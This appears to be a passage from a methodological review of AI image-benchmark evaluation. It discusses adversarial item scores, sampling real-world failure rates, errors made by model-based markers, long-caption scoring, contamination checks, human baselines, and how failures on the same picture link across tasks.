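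Sung and colleagues compared four sets of text questions using ten models. Their own trivia questions scored 0.31, and TrickMe, an older trivia set, scored 0.13. The other two sets, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, so they were no longer adversarial. The group also recalculated the scores using the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024. TrickMe's score fell sharply over that period, and the scores for FM2 and Bamboogle had been negative since 2022.

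AdvScore would help identify questions that entered a test because a model made a one-off mistake. Models mostly get such questions right when they answer them again, so μ is small or negative. Scores would probably differ greatly between the First Exam, where the best model already outscores people, and Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people are far ahead.

The method is expensive because it needs answers from skilled people, and Sung and colleagues applied it only to text. It also can't measure how often questions like those in the test come up in real life.

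### How often models fail in real use

Measuring how often a model fails in use requires a random sample of what people actually ask. VizWiz, which contains questions blind people asked about their own photographs, comes closer to this than most image tests. But it covers only one group of users, so the results may not apply to others.

A sample also has to be large. Estimating a failure rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes around 9,500 checked answers.

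Filtering could reduce this work if researchers also kept a random sample of the questions they would otherwise reject. Li points out that no reweighting of the remaining items can make up for items that a fixed rule always excludes. Reweighting does work if every item has a known chance of being included.

For example, suppose two models answer 10,000 real requests and disagree on 600. People check a third model's answers to all 600 and to 188 of the other 9,400, or one in 50. If the third model fails 180 of the 600 and two of the 188, it fails an estimated 180 + 2 × 50 = 280 requests in total, or 2.8%. This requires checking 788 answers instead of 10,000. But with only two failures in the smaller sample, the true number among the 9,400 could be anywhere from about a dozen to more than 300, so a careful study would check more of those answers.

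Disagreement is only one way to choose which answers to check. Rosenfeld and colleagues could predict whether a large closed model would answer correctly by measuring how stable small open models' answers were under harmless edits. The method needs no reference answers, so it could flag risky requests before anyone has checked them. The group tested it on models from 2024 and 2025, and it may work less well on current ones. Companies would also have to cooperate, because they hold the records of what users ask.

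### Using a model to mark answers

All three of the 2026 tests use a language model to mark the answers. If the marker wrongly rejects some correct answers, it inflates a low failure rate proportionally more than a high one. With 1% of correct answers wrongly rejected, a model that actually fails 40% of questions appears to fail 40.6%, while one that fails 2% appears to fail about 3%, which is roughly 50% too high.

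Kelly and colleagues made the most relevant check. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers without the images, and a second model reviewed its rejections with them. The second model flagged 3% of the rejected answers as possibly right. That is only about 0.3% of all attempts, so mistaken rejections probably have little effect on the average scores.

Another model did the checking, and it could make some of the same mistakes as the marker. It reviewed only failures, so the number of wrong answers that Gemini accepted is unknown. Using Gemini as the marker could also favour Google's own models, although OpenAI's models took the first two places.

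Wrongly accepted answers could matter more on HumanSightBench. A question counts as solved if any of three answers passes, so a marker that accepted 2% of wrong answers at random would count as solved about 6% of the questions a model always gets wrong. Su and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the marker. People would need to check random samples of accepted and rejected answers against the pictures to estimate both kinds of error.

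### Long captions

Short answers are easy to mark as right or wrong, but many people ask a model to describe a whole picture. If a description makes 20 separate claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such descriptions will contain at least one error.

A single right-or-wrong mark for the whole description would treat one wrong colour the same as ten invented objects. Counting wrong claims is fairer, but it favours models that write less. A model that makes four safe, correct claims would beat one that makes 20 claims and gets 19 right, even though the second description is more useful. A good measure would also count the important things a description leaves out, so people would first have to agree on what is important.

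In the audit of the ROCS retrieval test, 12% of the machine-written captions contained a false claim. The audit covered only 200 captions, each written to mention a particular object, so the figure is weak evidence about long descriptions or differences between models.

### Contamination

If a model has trained on a test's questions, a high score may reflect memorization. Kelly and colleagues try to prevent this by publishing only 112 of their 544 prompts and keeping the rest private. If a future model did much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, that would suggest it had trained on the public ones.

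The comparison can detect only large effects, because the public prompts make up 28 families and a family pass^4 of 85% on them has a margin of error of about 13 points. Private prompts don't stay entirely private, because testing a closed model means sending them to the company that runs it. Outsiders also can't check the reference answers while the prompts are private.

ImageNet-A has a different weakness. Its photographs came from public websites, so models may have trained on them. A new test could use photographs taken after a model's training ended, but this would help only until a later model trained on them.

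### Human baselines

Selection can distort human scores as well. Kelly and colleagues measured human accuracy using the same answers they had used to decide which questions to keep. Suppose each person had an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Average accuracy on the questions that at least three out of four people solved would be 87.5%, but new people would still average 80% on them.

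The actual figure rose from 80.3% to 90.8%. Part of this rise is probably real, because all four people solved 50.5% of the original questions, more than the roughly 41% that chance alone would produce. Testing new people on the final questions would show how much of the rise is real.

Humanity's Sixth Sense has a better baseline, but it has only one human answer per question. A fair comparison with models that answer six times would have the same people answer several variants of each question on different days. The variants would need to differ enough that people couldn't rely on remembering their earlier answers.

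### Linking failures on the same image

None of these measures shows whether a picture that a classifier gets wrong also causes errors in search or question answering. Jia and colleagues come closest, because they used ImageNet-A and the generated animals for classification, segmentation and VQA, but they report only averages for each task.

Averages can't reveal how far the failures overlap. Suppose an encoder misclassifies 400 of 1,000 pictures, and a VQA system built on it gives wrong answers about 300. The same picture could cause both failures in 300 cases, in none, or in about 120 if the failures are unrelated. To find out, researchers would have to publish the result for every picture and compare

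$$P(\text{VQA fails}\mid\text{classifier fails})\quad\text{with}\quad P(\text{VQA fails}\mid\text{classifier succeeds})$$

If the first probability is much higher than the second, classification failures help predict which pictures will cause failures in question answering. With 120 shared failures, both probabilities would be 30%, and classification results would not help predict those failures.

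Testing each picture only once would make the link between errors in the two tasks look weaker than it is, because some failures happen by chance. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shifting a picture by a few pixels can change the answer, so each picture would need several attempts with small shifts. Researchers would also have to compare pictures of similar overall difficulty, because a dark, cluttered photograph might cause errors in both tasks even if the tasks relied on different features of the encoder.

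The First Exam shows that this kind of item-by-item analysis is practical. Kelly and colleagues found that failing one prompt only weakly predicts failing others in the same family, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. Each prompt family tests one skill on different pictures, but to link tasks, a study would have to test different skills on the same picture.
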